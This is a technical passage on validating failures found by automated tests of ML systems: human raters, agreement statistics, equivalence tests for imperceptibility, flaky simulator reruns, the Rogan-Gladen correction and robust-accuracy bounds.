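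When an evaluation uses two automated graders, people should check both. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did this in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One grader helped to construct the test cases, and the other judged the final results. The researchers inspected equal numbers of reported successes and failures from each grader, and agreed with the first 94% of the time and the second 98%. In every disagreement, the grader had counted an attack as successful although the required effect had not occurred.

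The people in that study could look for an observable effect in the record of the agent's actions, and reading malicious text did not count. If a specification can define failure by such an effect, such as a deleted file, an ordinary program may be able to check for it without using a model to interpret the answer.

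## Asking people to judge the inputs

Testers measure the errors of validators and graders against human verdicts, but people make mistakes too. Their verdicts depend on the question, who answers it, and how the tester handles disagreements.

### Three questions that measure different things

Suppose a search has altered several house numbers that were each originally a 5. The table shows how people would probably answer three questions about them.

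| Altered image | "Which digit does this show, if any?" | "Is this a 5?" | "Does this look altered?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 with coloured noise around it | 5 | yes | yes |
| A realistic 1 | 1 | no | no |
| A digit halfway between 5 and 6 | 5 or 6 | often yes | perhaps |
| An almost white image | none | no | yes |

Only answers to the first question give the correct label of the altered image. A "no" to the second question could describe either a clear 1 or a blank image, so it doesn't show whether the network's new answer is right. The third question measures whether people notice the alteration, which is a poor guide to whether the image is valid and what its label should be.

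The second question also encourages people to say yes, which may have happened in the study by Merabishvili and colleagues. ImageNet's original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, without knowing what the other classes were. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* repeated this task with about 14 possible labels for each photograph. People often accepted many labels for the same photograph, including labels that could not all be right. They also often accepted a network's answer when it differed from the ImageNet label.

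A more recent check has the same weakness. In *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), language models sorted benchmark examples by the skill they test, and four people then reviewed the labels. They accepted 378 of 400, replaced 10, and marked the other 12 as unsure. The reviewers' final labels matched one another at least 92% of the time. The acceptance and agreement rates may both be too high, because every reviewer started from the same model-suggested label.

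### Designing the survey

Asking people for a label is easy with ten digits but impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Maryam and colleagues therefore used a shortlist of the expected class, the eight classes that the network most often predicted for that task, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". A list of only the seed's class and the network's answer would have drawn more attention to both.

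A survey needs a "none of these" option, or people have to guess when an image fits no label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* showed people deliberately ambiguous digits and let them answer only 0 to 9, so the results can't show which images people found meaningless. A separate "can't tell" option is also useful, because a digit too smudged to identify is different from a picture with no digit.

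People may need encouragement to use these options. The experiments in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) began with a colour-vision test that included an image with no digit. Many people failed the first version because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so the researchers changed the instructions to emphasise that answer.

Raters should not know what the network answered or which attack produced the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a similar procedure for checking automated judges. Two people, each working in a different order, labelled every answer without seeing the judges' verdicts. A third person settled their 99 disagreements without seeing either label. The researchers then froze the labels before finding out which model gave each answer.

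Mixing in unaltered inputs keeps raters from assuming that every image has been altered, and shows how often they misread ordinary images. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, raters saw the altered images first and the unaltered versions afterwards. This order kept the clean photographs from revealing the answers, but the raters knew that the first set had fooled the network. It would be better to mix the two kinds and show each person only one version of each seed.

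Attention checks can exclude many participants. The experiment with ambiguous digits excluded 154 of 400 because of their answers on check images. Check images must have an obvious answer, and the tester should set the pass mark in advance. Otherwise, the check may exclude careful people who see an ambiguous image differently.

Raters should have as long as they like unless the specification concerns quick decisions. In the brief-viewing experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, people tended to respond more slowly to adversarial images than to control images, which suggests that the altered images were harder to judge. Recording the time is still useful, because someone who spends half a second on each image probably isn't looking properly.

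Raters need specialist knowledge to label specialist data. ImageNet contains 24 breeds of terrier, and most people can't tell them apart. If raters all choose the same wrong breed, their agreement makes the error look like a reliable label. Researchers can test whether raters are capable of the task by showing them unaltered images whose labels experts have confirmed.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 images is valid (the counts are invented):

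| | Second person: valid | Second person: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First person: valid | 85 | 5 |
| First person: invalid | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 images. Each person calls 90% of the images valid, so if they answered at random at that rate, both would say "valid" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "invalid" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level,

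κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Like Fleiss' kappa, it is 1 when agreement is perfect. The low value reflects a real problem, since the two people agree on only 5 of the 15 images that either of them called invalid.

If each person had called half the images valid, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Testers should therefore report both agreement and kappa. *VRIQ* (2026), for example, reports that a language model judging image descriptions agreed with people 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. With the lopsided answers in the table, 92.8% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.60.

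Neither figure shows that the labels are right. In *KnowVis* (2026), five people answered the same 288 questions about generated pictures and were unanimous on 83% of them, but the paper points out that this consistency does not prove that every label is factually correct. This matters more for a terrier's breed than for a house number, because the specification defines the correct house number as the one competent people see.

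### What to do when people disagree

The simplest response is to discard disputed images, but this can make the remaining failures look more valid than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 reported failures are valid. Each rater recognises a valid image 90% of the time but an invalid one only 60% of the time, because people try to find a digit in whatever they see. If two raters make independent errors, the expected counts are:

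| | Both accept | Both reject | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 valid images | 48.6 | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| 40 invalid images | 6.4 | 14.4 | 19.2 |
| Total | 55 | 15 | 30 |

Discarding the 30 disputed images raises the validity rate from its true value of 60% to 55/70, or 79%, because most of those images are invalid.

How a study counts disputed images makes a large difference to the validity rate it reports. In the 220-rater study, Riccio and Tonella discarded disputed images and reported that 77% of DeepXplore's house numbers were valid. Of the 100 images, both raters accepted 52, both rejected 16, and they disagreed on 32. Even if every agreed verdict was right, the true rate could be anywhere from 52% to 84%. Maryam and colleagues asked nearly the same question but kept disputed images in the total, which in effect counts them as invalid. The two studies' validity rates are therefore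 not directly comparable.

Taking the majority of three answers keeps every image. In the invented example, it would give a validity rate of 72%, which is better than 79% but still too high. A majority of five would hardly improve on that, since extra raters only slowly correct an error that most people are inclined to make. Asking a third person only about disputed images, as in the careful procedure above, requires fewer answers but doesn't correct mistakes that the first two people both made.

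Some images have no single answer, and a majority vote hides this. A tester can instead keep the whole distribution of answers, as the experiment with ambiguous digits did for 19,943 images. People's answers varied on more than half of them. If half the raters see a 3 and half see a 5, a specification might accept either answer from the network or exclude the image.

A useful distribution needs many answers per image, but that experiment had only about six after the exclusions. An image counted as divided between two digits if they received at least 80% of the answers together and at least 10% each. With six answers, one person's mistake is enough to put a digit above 10%.

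Whichever method testers choose, they should report how many images were disputed and calculate the validity rate twice, once counting all the disputed images as valid and once counting them all as invalid.

### SCOOTER and the claim of imperceptibility

Unrestricted attacks have no perturbation budget and may recolour or redraw parts of an image. Researchers often claim that people can't see these changes, and Fazlija and colleagues developed SCOOTER to test that.

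They begin with a formal definition. Let x be a seed with exactly one correct label, which the network f predicts correctly. Let P(y | x) be the share of people who would give x the label y, and let R(x) be a person's rating of how real x looks. The altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if the change is not defined by a limit on pixel distance and three conditions hold:

- argmax P(y | x′) = argmax P(y | x). People's most common label is the same before and after the change.
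- f(x′) ≠ argmax P(y | x′). The network gives a different answer from people.
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ. The average ratings of the altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ.

The first two conditions describe a label-preserving change that causes a genuine failure, and the third requires the change to be imperceptible. Each seed must have one correct label so that an attack can't succeed by moving the network's answer from one object in the picture to another. To meet this requirement, the researchers selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed one labelled object and had no watermarks, filters or other obvious edits.

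They recruited people online who reported being fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and then identify the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The researchers hid six attention checks among them, of which three were badly corrupted photographs and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two or more. Across six experiments, they invited 599 people and obtained 346 complete sets of ratings.

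They chose the sample size by simulation. After three experiments with 61 to 74 participants each, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each experiment. The average rating of unaltered photographs hardly varied between groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.04, so they settled on 50 people per attack. They set Δ at 0.2 because the most extreme groups differed from the overall average by about that much.

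This method probably makes the averages look too stable, because two groups of 50 drawn from the same 61 people consist mostly of the same people. Allowing for this overlap, the standard deviation for a fresh group of 50 would be about 0.06. The margin of 0.2 also reflects how much ratings vary by chance, not how large a difference matters to viewers. A full power analysis would calculate how often the study would correctly find an attack imperceptible.

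### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that altered and unaltered images receive the same average rating, and look for evidence against this. A study with too few raters may find none even if the ratings differ. In an equivalence test, researchers instead assume that the average ratings differ by more than a chosen margin, and have to show that they don't.

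SCOOTER uses a procedure called two one-sided tests. One test checks that the difference is above −0.2, and the other that it is below 0.2. At the usual 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those limits. Here are two invented studies:

| | Few raters | Many raters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average rating | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval | −0.19 to 0.79 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
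| Ordinary test | no significant difference | significant difference |
| 90% interval | −0.11 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Equivalence test, margin 0.2 | not shown | shown |

The small study could not rule out a large difference, but with an ordinary test it could still be reported as finding no difference. The large study found a real difference that was too small to matter under the chosen margin.

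In SCOOTER, none of the six attacks passed. All of them targeted a network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255.

| Attack | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
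| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (diffusion model) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion model) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people can see a difference, just as failing an ordinary test for a difference does not prove that there is none. But even the smallest difference in this study was more than five times the margin, so the conclusion that people can see a difference is secure. A seventh attack, designed to fool networks it had no access to, also failed the equivalence test, with a difference of 1.01.

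People were not fully confident that even the unaltered photographs were real, and they became less confident when the altered images were subtler. Without the unaltered photographs for comparison, a tester might have mistaken this general suspicion for evidence of alteration.

The results apply to people who were looking for changes. They had learned from the instructions to watch for odd colours and sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. Someone who came across one of these images elsewhere might not notice the changes. Attacks on the robust network may also have needed larger changes than attacks on an ordinary network would.

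### A visible change can leave a valid test

SCOOTER's results do not show that the failures were false. If an attack turns the wall behind a teapot bright red, the image still shows a teapot, so the visible change matters only if the specification requires the image to look unaltered.

The study also can't show how many of the failures were genuine, because the raters never named the object. The researchers describe ACA's pictures as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, with the main object often drawn in an abstract way. Some may no longer match their original label. A tester who needs both answers should ask people to name the object first and ask about alterations afterwards or in a separate survey, so that suspicion doesn't influence the label.

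### How many failures to check

People rarely need to judge every reported failure. For a random sample, the number needed to estimate a share p to within a margin m at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m².

The tester doesn't know p in advance, so it is safest to use 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points,

n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 384.16,

so 385 failures are enough. For a margin of 10 points, the answer is 96.04, or 97 failures. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

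The total number of failures has little effect on the required sample size unless the total is small. For the 2,629 failures in the CIFAR-10 study, a standard correction reduces the sample from 385 to 336. However, a tester who wants a separate estimate for each of six networks needs a full sample from each, or 2,310 images in all. A search may also return many near-identical failures from one seed, and 385 of these contain much less information than 385 failures from different seeds. Sampling one failure per seed avoids this, but the estimated share of genuine failures then counts each seed equally, however many failures it produced.

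With three raters per image, 385 failures require 1,155 judgements. SCOOTER's participants took about seven seconds per image. At that rate, the judgements would take a little over two hours in total, excluding instructions and checks, though naming an object may take longer.

The margin of error covers only chance in which images were sampled. It doesn't cover bias from a leading question or mistakes by careless raters, and a larger sample won't correct either. Disputed images add further uncertainty. If people accept 250 of 385 images, reject 97 and disagree on 38, the share of valid images in the sample lies between 65% and 75% before the tester adds any margin for sampling.

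### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can rate images much more cheaply than people can. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for human raters and had it rate each image separately. Rating all 2,966 photographs this way would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for one human study.

GPT-4o rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real. It rated 89% to 95% of the images altered by four of the attacks as modified, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. For AdvPP, people's average rating was −0.52 and GPT-4o's was +0.50, on opposite sides of the scale. GPT-4o was least reliable on the attack that people found hardest to detect. A tester could use it to reject an obviously visible attack before paying for a human study, but not to confirm that an attack is invisible.

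That experiment was about visible alterations. When asked what an image showed, GPT-4 chose the original CIFAR-10 label much less often than people did in the earlier study.

Newer models can agree closely with people, but the results depend heavily on how the tester asks. *GenOlympiad* (2026) compared an automated procedure with the majority vote of three people on 365 questions about generated pictures, and the procedure matched the majority on 95.3%. On 117 questions that required specific visual evidence, the model agreed with people only 68.4% of the time when asked directly. Requiring it to base its answer on evidence raised this to 91.5%.

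*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to sort generated pictures into four categories. When asked to choose a category directly, the model had a kappa of 0.46 with human labels, compared with 0.58 for the full procedure. On one type of prompt, the model's kappa with people was 0.41, while two people reached 0.75 with each other. Since people could agree on those pictures, the low figure suggests a weakness in the model.

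A good result for one model is weak evidence that another will do well. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four vision-language models on the same 2,400 human-labelled examples, and their kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. In *GenOlympiad*, three models agreed with one another more than 96% of the time, but they could be making the same mistakes.

A model's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with one another. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes five experiments with three human raters each. In four of them, a model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed. On another task, with one human rater, the model did worse. It judged that a reflection had disappeared from 16 of 85 pictures, while the person counted 44.

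These 2026 studies used pictures from image generators, not adversarial inputs. Changes that fool the network under test may also fool the rating model, so its agreement with people could be lower on reported failures. A tester should therefore calibrate the rating model like any other validator, on human-labelled images from the same attack and network.

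## From reported failures to a failure rate

A tester can have people judge a sample of the reported failures, then use their verdicts to estimate how many of the rest are genuine. Before using the verdicts, the tester should rerun each reported failure, because some systems and simulators give different results for the same input.

### Running each failure again

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. Searches tend to collect flaky tests because they keep whatever fails. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmless driving scenarios once each, and a simulator glitch causes a crash in 2% of runs, so the search reports about 20 failures. If the tester reruns those 20 scenarios once each, probably none will crash again. A failure rate calculated from reruns should exclude the original run, because the search selected that run for failing.

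Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is. They scored each run by how close the car came to breaking a requirement, such as keeping clear of other vehicles. If f₁ to fₙ are the scores from n runs of one test, its soft flakiness is

max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).

A test is hard flaky if its scores fall on both sides of the pass mark, so that the verdict changes.

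Across five combinations of simulator and driving software, scores varied notably in 4% to 68% of tests, and the verdict changed in 1% to 74%. In one scenario, the car avoided a cyclist on the first run but hit the cyclist on the second. In another, an ordinary drive, the car left the road on the fifth run, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

Other estimates also vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) gives 1% to 5%, depending on how failure is defined. Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found a much higher rate in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that about a third of the scenarios in that study were potentially flaky,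 with causes including bugs and the simulator's rendering engine.

The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. That removes glitches, but it can also remove dangerous behaviour that occurs only occasionally, so the tester should first find out where the variation comes from. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies two systems whose variation comes from different sources. One is a program that assigns lifts to waiting passengers. Its simulator always behaves the same way, but the program makes random choices, as it would in a real building. If it fails on 3 of 30 runs, it has a genuine failure that occurs about 10% of the time. The same applies to a chatbot that draws its answers at random.

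The other system is a small rover that steers by camera. Its results vary because of the simulator's physics, the time the rover takes to process each image, and delays in messages between its components. A real rover would have some of those delays, so a tester can't assume the simulator caused every intermittent failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running tests in two simulators and treating the results as more reliable when they agree. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be genuine if the other simulator models the relevant conditions badly.

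The number of runs also affects the failure count. A scenario that causes a crash 10% of the time will produce at least one crash in 65% of batches of ten runs, and in 96% of batches of thirty. In a comparison by Amini and colleagues, a random search that ran each test several times and kept the worst score found between 12 and 888 more failures than one that ran each test once. A fair comparison between two systems therefore needs the same number of runs for each, and how often a failure occurs is more informative than whether it ever occurred.

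Rerunning tests in a simulator takes a lot of computing time. On three of the set-ups, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run, with F-measures of 82% to 96%. A tester could use such a classifier to decide which failures to rerun most often, but the classifier can't show whether a failure is genuine.

### Shortening a test whose result varies

A failure is easier to check if the test that causes it is short. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and keeping each removal if the test still fails. Valle and colleagues describe a rover that leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The method drops everything after that point, then starts the rover from position 9. If the rover still leaves the track, the method tries position 13, then 15. If the rover stays on the track from 15, the method goes back to 14.

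One run per attempt isn't enough when results vary, because a removal may seem to cure the failure by luck. Valle and colleagues' basic version therefore works as follows:

1. Run the original test repeatedly, group similar failures together, and choose the most common group.
2. Remove part of the test and run the shorter version 30 times.
3. Use Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, to check that the shorter version produces the chosen failure about as often as the original, or more often.
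4. Use the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two sets of measurements, to check that the failures are alike.
5. If both checks succeed, remove more. Otherwise, put some of the removed part back.

A faster version tries most removals only once and saves the repeated runs for confirmation. In three of six lift scenarios, both versions produced shortened tests that reproduced the failure every time. For the rover, the faster version's median reproduction rate was 100% on two tracks and above 80% on the third. The researchers report that shortened tests reproduced failures more reliably than the originals. They suggest that a long run gives random variation more time to change the outcome. The way the method selects removals may also contribute, because it accepts a removal that makes the failure more frequent and rejects one that makes it much rarer.

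The shortened test is useful for finding the cause, but the tester should calculate the failure rate from the original tests. A shortened test is a new input, and it may fail more often than the original. It also needs its own validity check, because the rover might never start from position 14 in actual use.

### Correcting for an imperfect check

Suppose 1,000 failures have survived the reruns, and a validator accepts 700 of them as valid. The true number depends on two error rates, which the tester estimates from human verdicts:

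- Sensitivity is the share of valid failures that the validator accepts. It is the same as recall.
- Specificity is the share of invalid failures that the validator rejects.

Let p be the true share of valid failures. The validator accepts most of the valid ones and, by mistake, some of the invalid ones, so

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening:

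p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, p is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30/0.55, or about 54.5%, so about 545 of the 1,000 failures are valid. As a check, a validator with these rates would accept about 518 of the 545 valid failures (95%) and 182 of the 455 invalid ones (40%), for a total of 700.

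Multiplying the 700 accepted failures by the validator's precision would give only 518 valid failures, omitting the 27 that the validator rejected.

The meaning of the result depends on what people judged. If they judged only whether each image showed a readable digit, the 545 include readable images whose correct label has changed. To estimate genuine failures, they must also judge whether the system's answer was wrong.

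### How uncertain the corrected share is

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If people judged m₁ valid and m₀ invalid failures to obtain them, and the validator checked n failures, the standard error of p is approximately the square root of

[a(1 − a)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·t(1 − t)/m₀] / (s + t − 1)²,

where a is the observed share, s is the sensitivity and t is the specificity. With 100 human verdicts of each kind, the standard error is about 5.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for p runs from about 44% to 65%. With 400 of each kind, it narrows to between 48% and 61%. In the smaller audit, more than half of the variance comes from the specificity, so further verdicts on invalid failures would help most.

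If people have judged a random sample of the same 1,000 failures, the tester can get a more precise answer without the formula. In a sample of 200, the validator would typically have accepted 140 and rejected 60. People would find about 74% of the accepted ones valid and 9% of the rejected ones. Weighting these by the validator's totals gives

0.70 × 74% + 0.30 × 9% ≈ 54.5%,

with a margin of about 6 points instead of 10. The formula is most useful when the human verdicts come from an earlier batch and the tester has reason to think the validator's error rates still hold.

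These intervals treat the failures as independent, so the true interval is wider if many near-identical failures come from one seed.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is zero if the validator accepts valid and invalid images equally often. A divisor near zero magnifies small errors. On the 914 images that Riccio and Tonella's raters agreed on, SelfOracle accepted 86.9% of the valid images and rejected 30.5% of the invalid ones. The divisor is then 0.174, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share changes the result by about 5.7 points.

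The formula can also give impossible results. Maple and colleagues' graders flagged 18.65% of the benchmark answers as violations. Correcting that figure with the error rates they measured for the graders gives an estimated true share of −42%. Replacing this with zero would hide the fact that at least one of the error rates does not apply to the benchmark's answers.

Wrong error rates are harder to notice when they give a believable answer. In the example of 1,000 failures, the corrected share would be 44% if the true specificity were 0.50, and 62% if it were 0.70. A tester who has to borrow error rates from another search tool or network should report results for a range of plausible values. Error rates from a random sample of generated images may be just as unsuitable, since validity in DILLEMA was much lower among failures.

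### Three robust accuracies from the same counts

The tester then has to decide what to do with seeds for which the search found only an invalid image. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the network resisted the attack on 7,371 of 10,000 seeds. Based on the raters' verdicts, 1,902 of the other 2,629 were valid failures and 727 were invalid, so this decision affects more than 7% of the seeds.

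| Treatment of the 727 invalid images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Drop their seeds | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count them as passes | (7,371 + 727) / 10,000 | 80.98% |

Counting the invalid images as failures may penalise the network for correct answers. They shouldn't be counted as passes either, because an invalid image doesn't show that the network classifies every valid image near the seed correctly. The attack was designed only to change the network's answer, not to keep the image recognisable to people. Another image within the same budget might still show the original horse and be misclassified, and a search restricted to valid images might find it.

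The 727 seeds are therefore unresolved. Only 1,902 seeds have a confirmed valid failure, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 80.98%. If a new search found valid failures for half of the unresolved seeds, this upper bound would fall to about 77.3%, and if it found them for all 727, the bound would fall to 73.71%. Robust accuracy could be even lower, because a stronger search might also succeed on some of the 7,371 seeds that this attack failed to break.

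Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images. This gives the same result as assuming that 79.49% of the unresolved seeds would survive a search for valid failures, the same rate as among the other seeds. That seems optimistic, since the attack has already changed the network's answer on all the unresolved seeds. Dropping the images also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network's score rises only from about 81% to 82% of the human estimate.

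The upper bound of 80.98% depends on the raters' judgments. If 100 of the 1,902 images they judged valid were actually invalid, the bound would rise by one percentage point. When a tester estimates the number of valid failures from a sample, the bound should use the lower end of the interval. For example, suppose the 1,000 failures in the earlier example came from 1,000 of 2,000 seeds. The best estimate, that 54.5% of the failures are valid, gives a bound of 1 − 545/2,000, or about 73%. The lower end of the interval, 44%, gives the more cautious bound of 78%, which the tester should report.

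A tester can sometimes lower the bound without a new search. About 630 of the 2,629 failures came from seeds that the network misclassified before the attack. An unaltered photograph is within any perturbation budget, so if people confirm its original label, the seed has a genuine failure whatever the altered version shows. The three human raters also labelled the unaltered photographs, so their existing labels would be enough for this check. Only a new search with validity constraints can narrow the answer for the remaining unresolved seeds.

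### When the search can use the validator's verdicts

If that new search discards every image that a validator rejects, it will still keep the invalid images that the validator wrongly accepts.

Suppose that valid failures exist for 500 seeds and only invalid ones for another 500. The validator still wrongly accepts 40% of invalid images. For each seed, the search makes up to ten altered images that fool the network and stops at the first one the validator accepts. If the validator's errors are independent, the search obtains an accepted invalid image for

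1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%

of the second 500 seeds. If it also finds an accepted valid image for each of the first 500, it reports 997 failures, of which 497 are false. The validator accepts all 997. Its specificity was 60% on ordinary failures but is zero on these, because the search has already removed every image that the validator would reject. With the old error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula would put the share of valid failures at 109%.

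A gradient search can exploit the validator more directly. If the search objective includes the validator's score, each step changes the image to raise that score, whether or not people find the image easier to read. For example, a digit darkened until it disappears could be misclassified by the network and also score well with an autoencoder that reconstructs almost black images accurately.

As with graders for free-text answers, the tester needs a held-out check that the search never uses and that makes different mistakes from the validator inside the search. The tester should also avoid using this check to choose the search settings, because trying 20 settings and keeping the one with the most confirmed failures selects partly for the check's errors. The safest held-out check is human judgement of a fresh random sample of the final failures.

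One warning sign is that many accepted images score just above the validator's cut-off. Another is that a held-out check rejects many more failures from the new search than from a search without the validator.

### Comparing two models

Uncorrected failure counts can be unfair to better models even when every model faces the same search. In their 2020 study of DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella compared a good and a poor version of each of two systems. Here, a digit is "valid" if one person recognised it as the seed's digit, and a road is "valid" if its sharpest bend met the design guideline.

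| System | Failures checked | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, better classifier | 90 | 69 | 23% |
| Digits, weaker classifier | 90 | 82 | 9% |
| Roads, better car | 142 | 1 | 99% |
| Roads, weaker car | 229 | 56 | 76% |

The weaker car failed on 1.6 times as many roads as the better one in the uncorrected count, and on 56 times as many when only valid roads are counted. The exact ratio means little because it depends on a single road, which met the guideline by less than half a foot. DeepJanus also keeps only failures that differ enough from one another, so the counts are not failure rates. But a separate survey that did not use the guideline also favored the better car. Participants compared 100 pairs of roads, one from each car's failures, with two participants judging each pair. Both found the weaker car's road easier to drive in 79 pairs and the better car's in 9.

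This is probably because a better system handles more of the easy cases, so the search has to make larger changes to the input to make it fail. Using one average validity rate for both models would preserve the bias, so each model needs its own audit.

Auditing each model's failures separately may still not show which model is more robust. In an invented comparison, each model is tested on 1,000 seeds. Model A has 300 reported failures, of which 90 are invalid, and model B has 280, of which 14 are invalid. The uncorrected robust accuracies are 70% for A and 72% for B. Counting only valid failures gives upper bounds of 79% and 73.4%, which reverses the ranking. But if a new search found valid failures for all 90 of A's unresolved seeds, A's upper bound would fall back to 70%. The tester has to resolve enough of those seeds before calling A more robust.

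Testing every model on the same set of confirmed failures avoids differences in validity rate between models, but it biases the comparison towards models that the attack didn't target. GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 images that had fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. They point out that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust, because the attack had targeted only their network.

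### What a report should state

- The definition of a genuine failure, including which inputs are valid and who decides the correct answer.
- The number of seeds, how many the system misread before the search, and the search's limits on changes, attempts and computing time.
- The number of reruns per failure, how often each failure recurred, and whether the variation came from the system or from the test equipment.
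- The numbers of reported, reproduced and human-checked failures, with separate counts for genuine, false and disputed ones.
- The sensitivity and specificity of each automated check, the number of human verdicts behind each figure, and which failures people judged.
- Whether the search had access to the check, and the result of the held-out check.
- The robust accuracy under all three treatments of invalid images, with a 95% interval where the counts come from a sample, and the number of unresolved seeds.
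- All of these figures separately for each model in a comparison.
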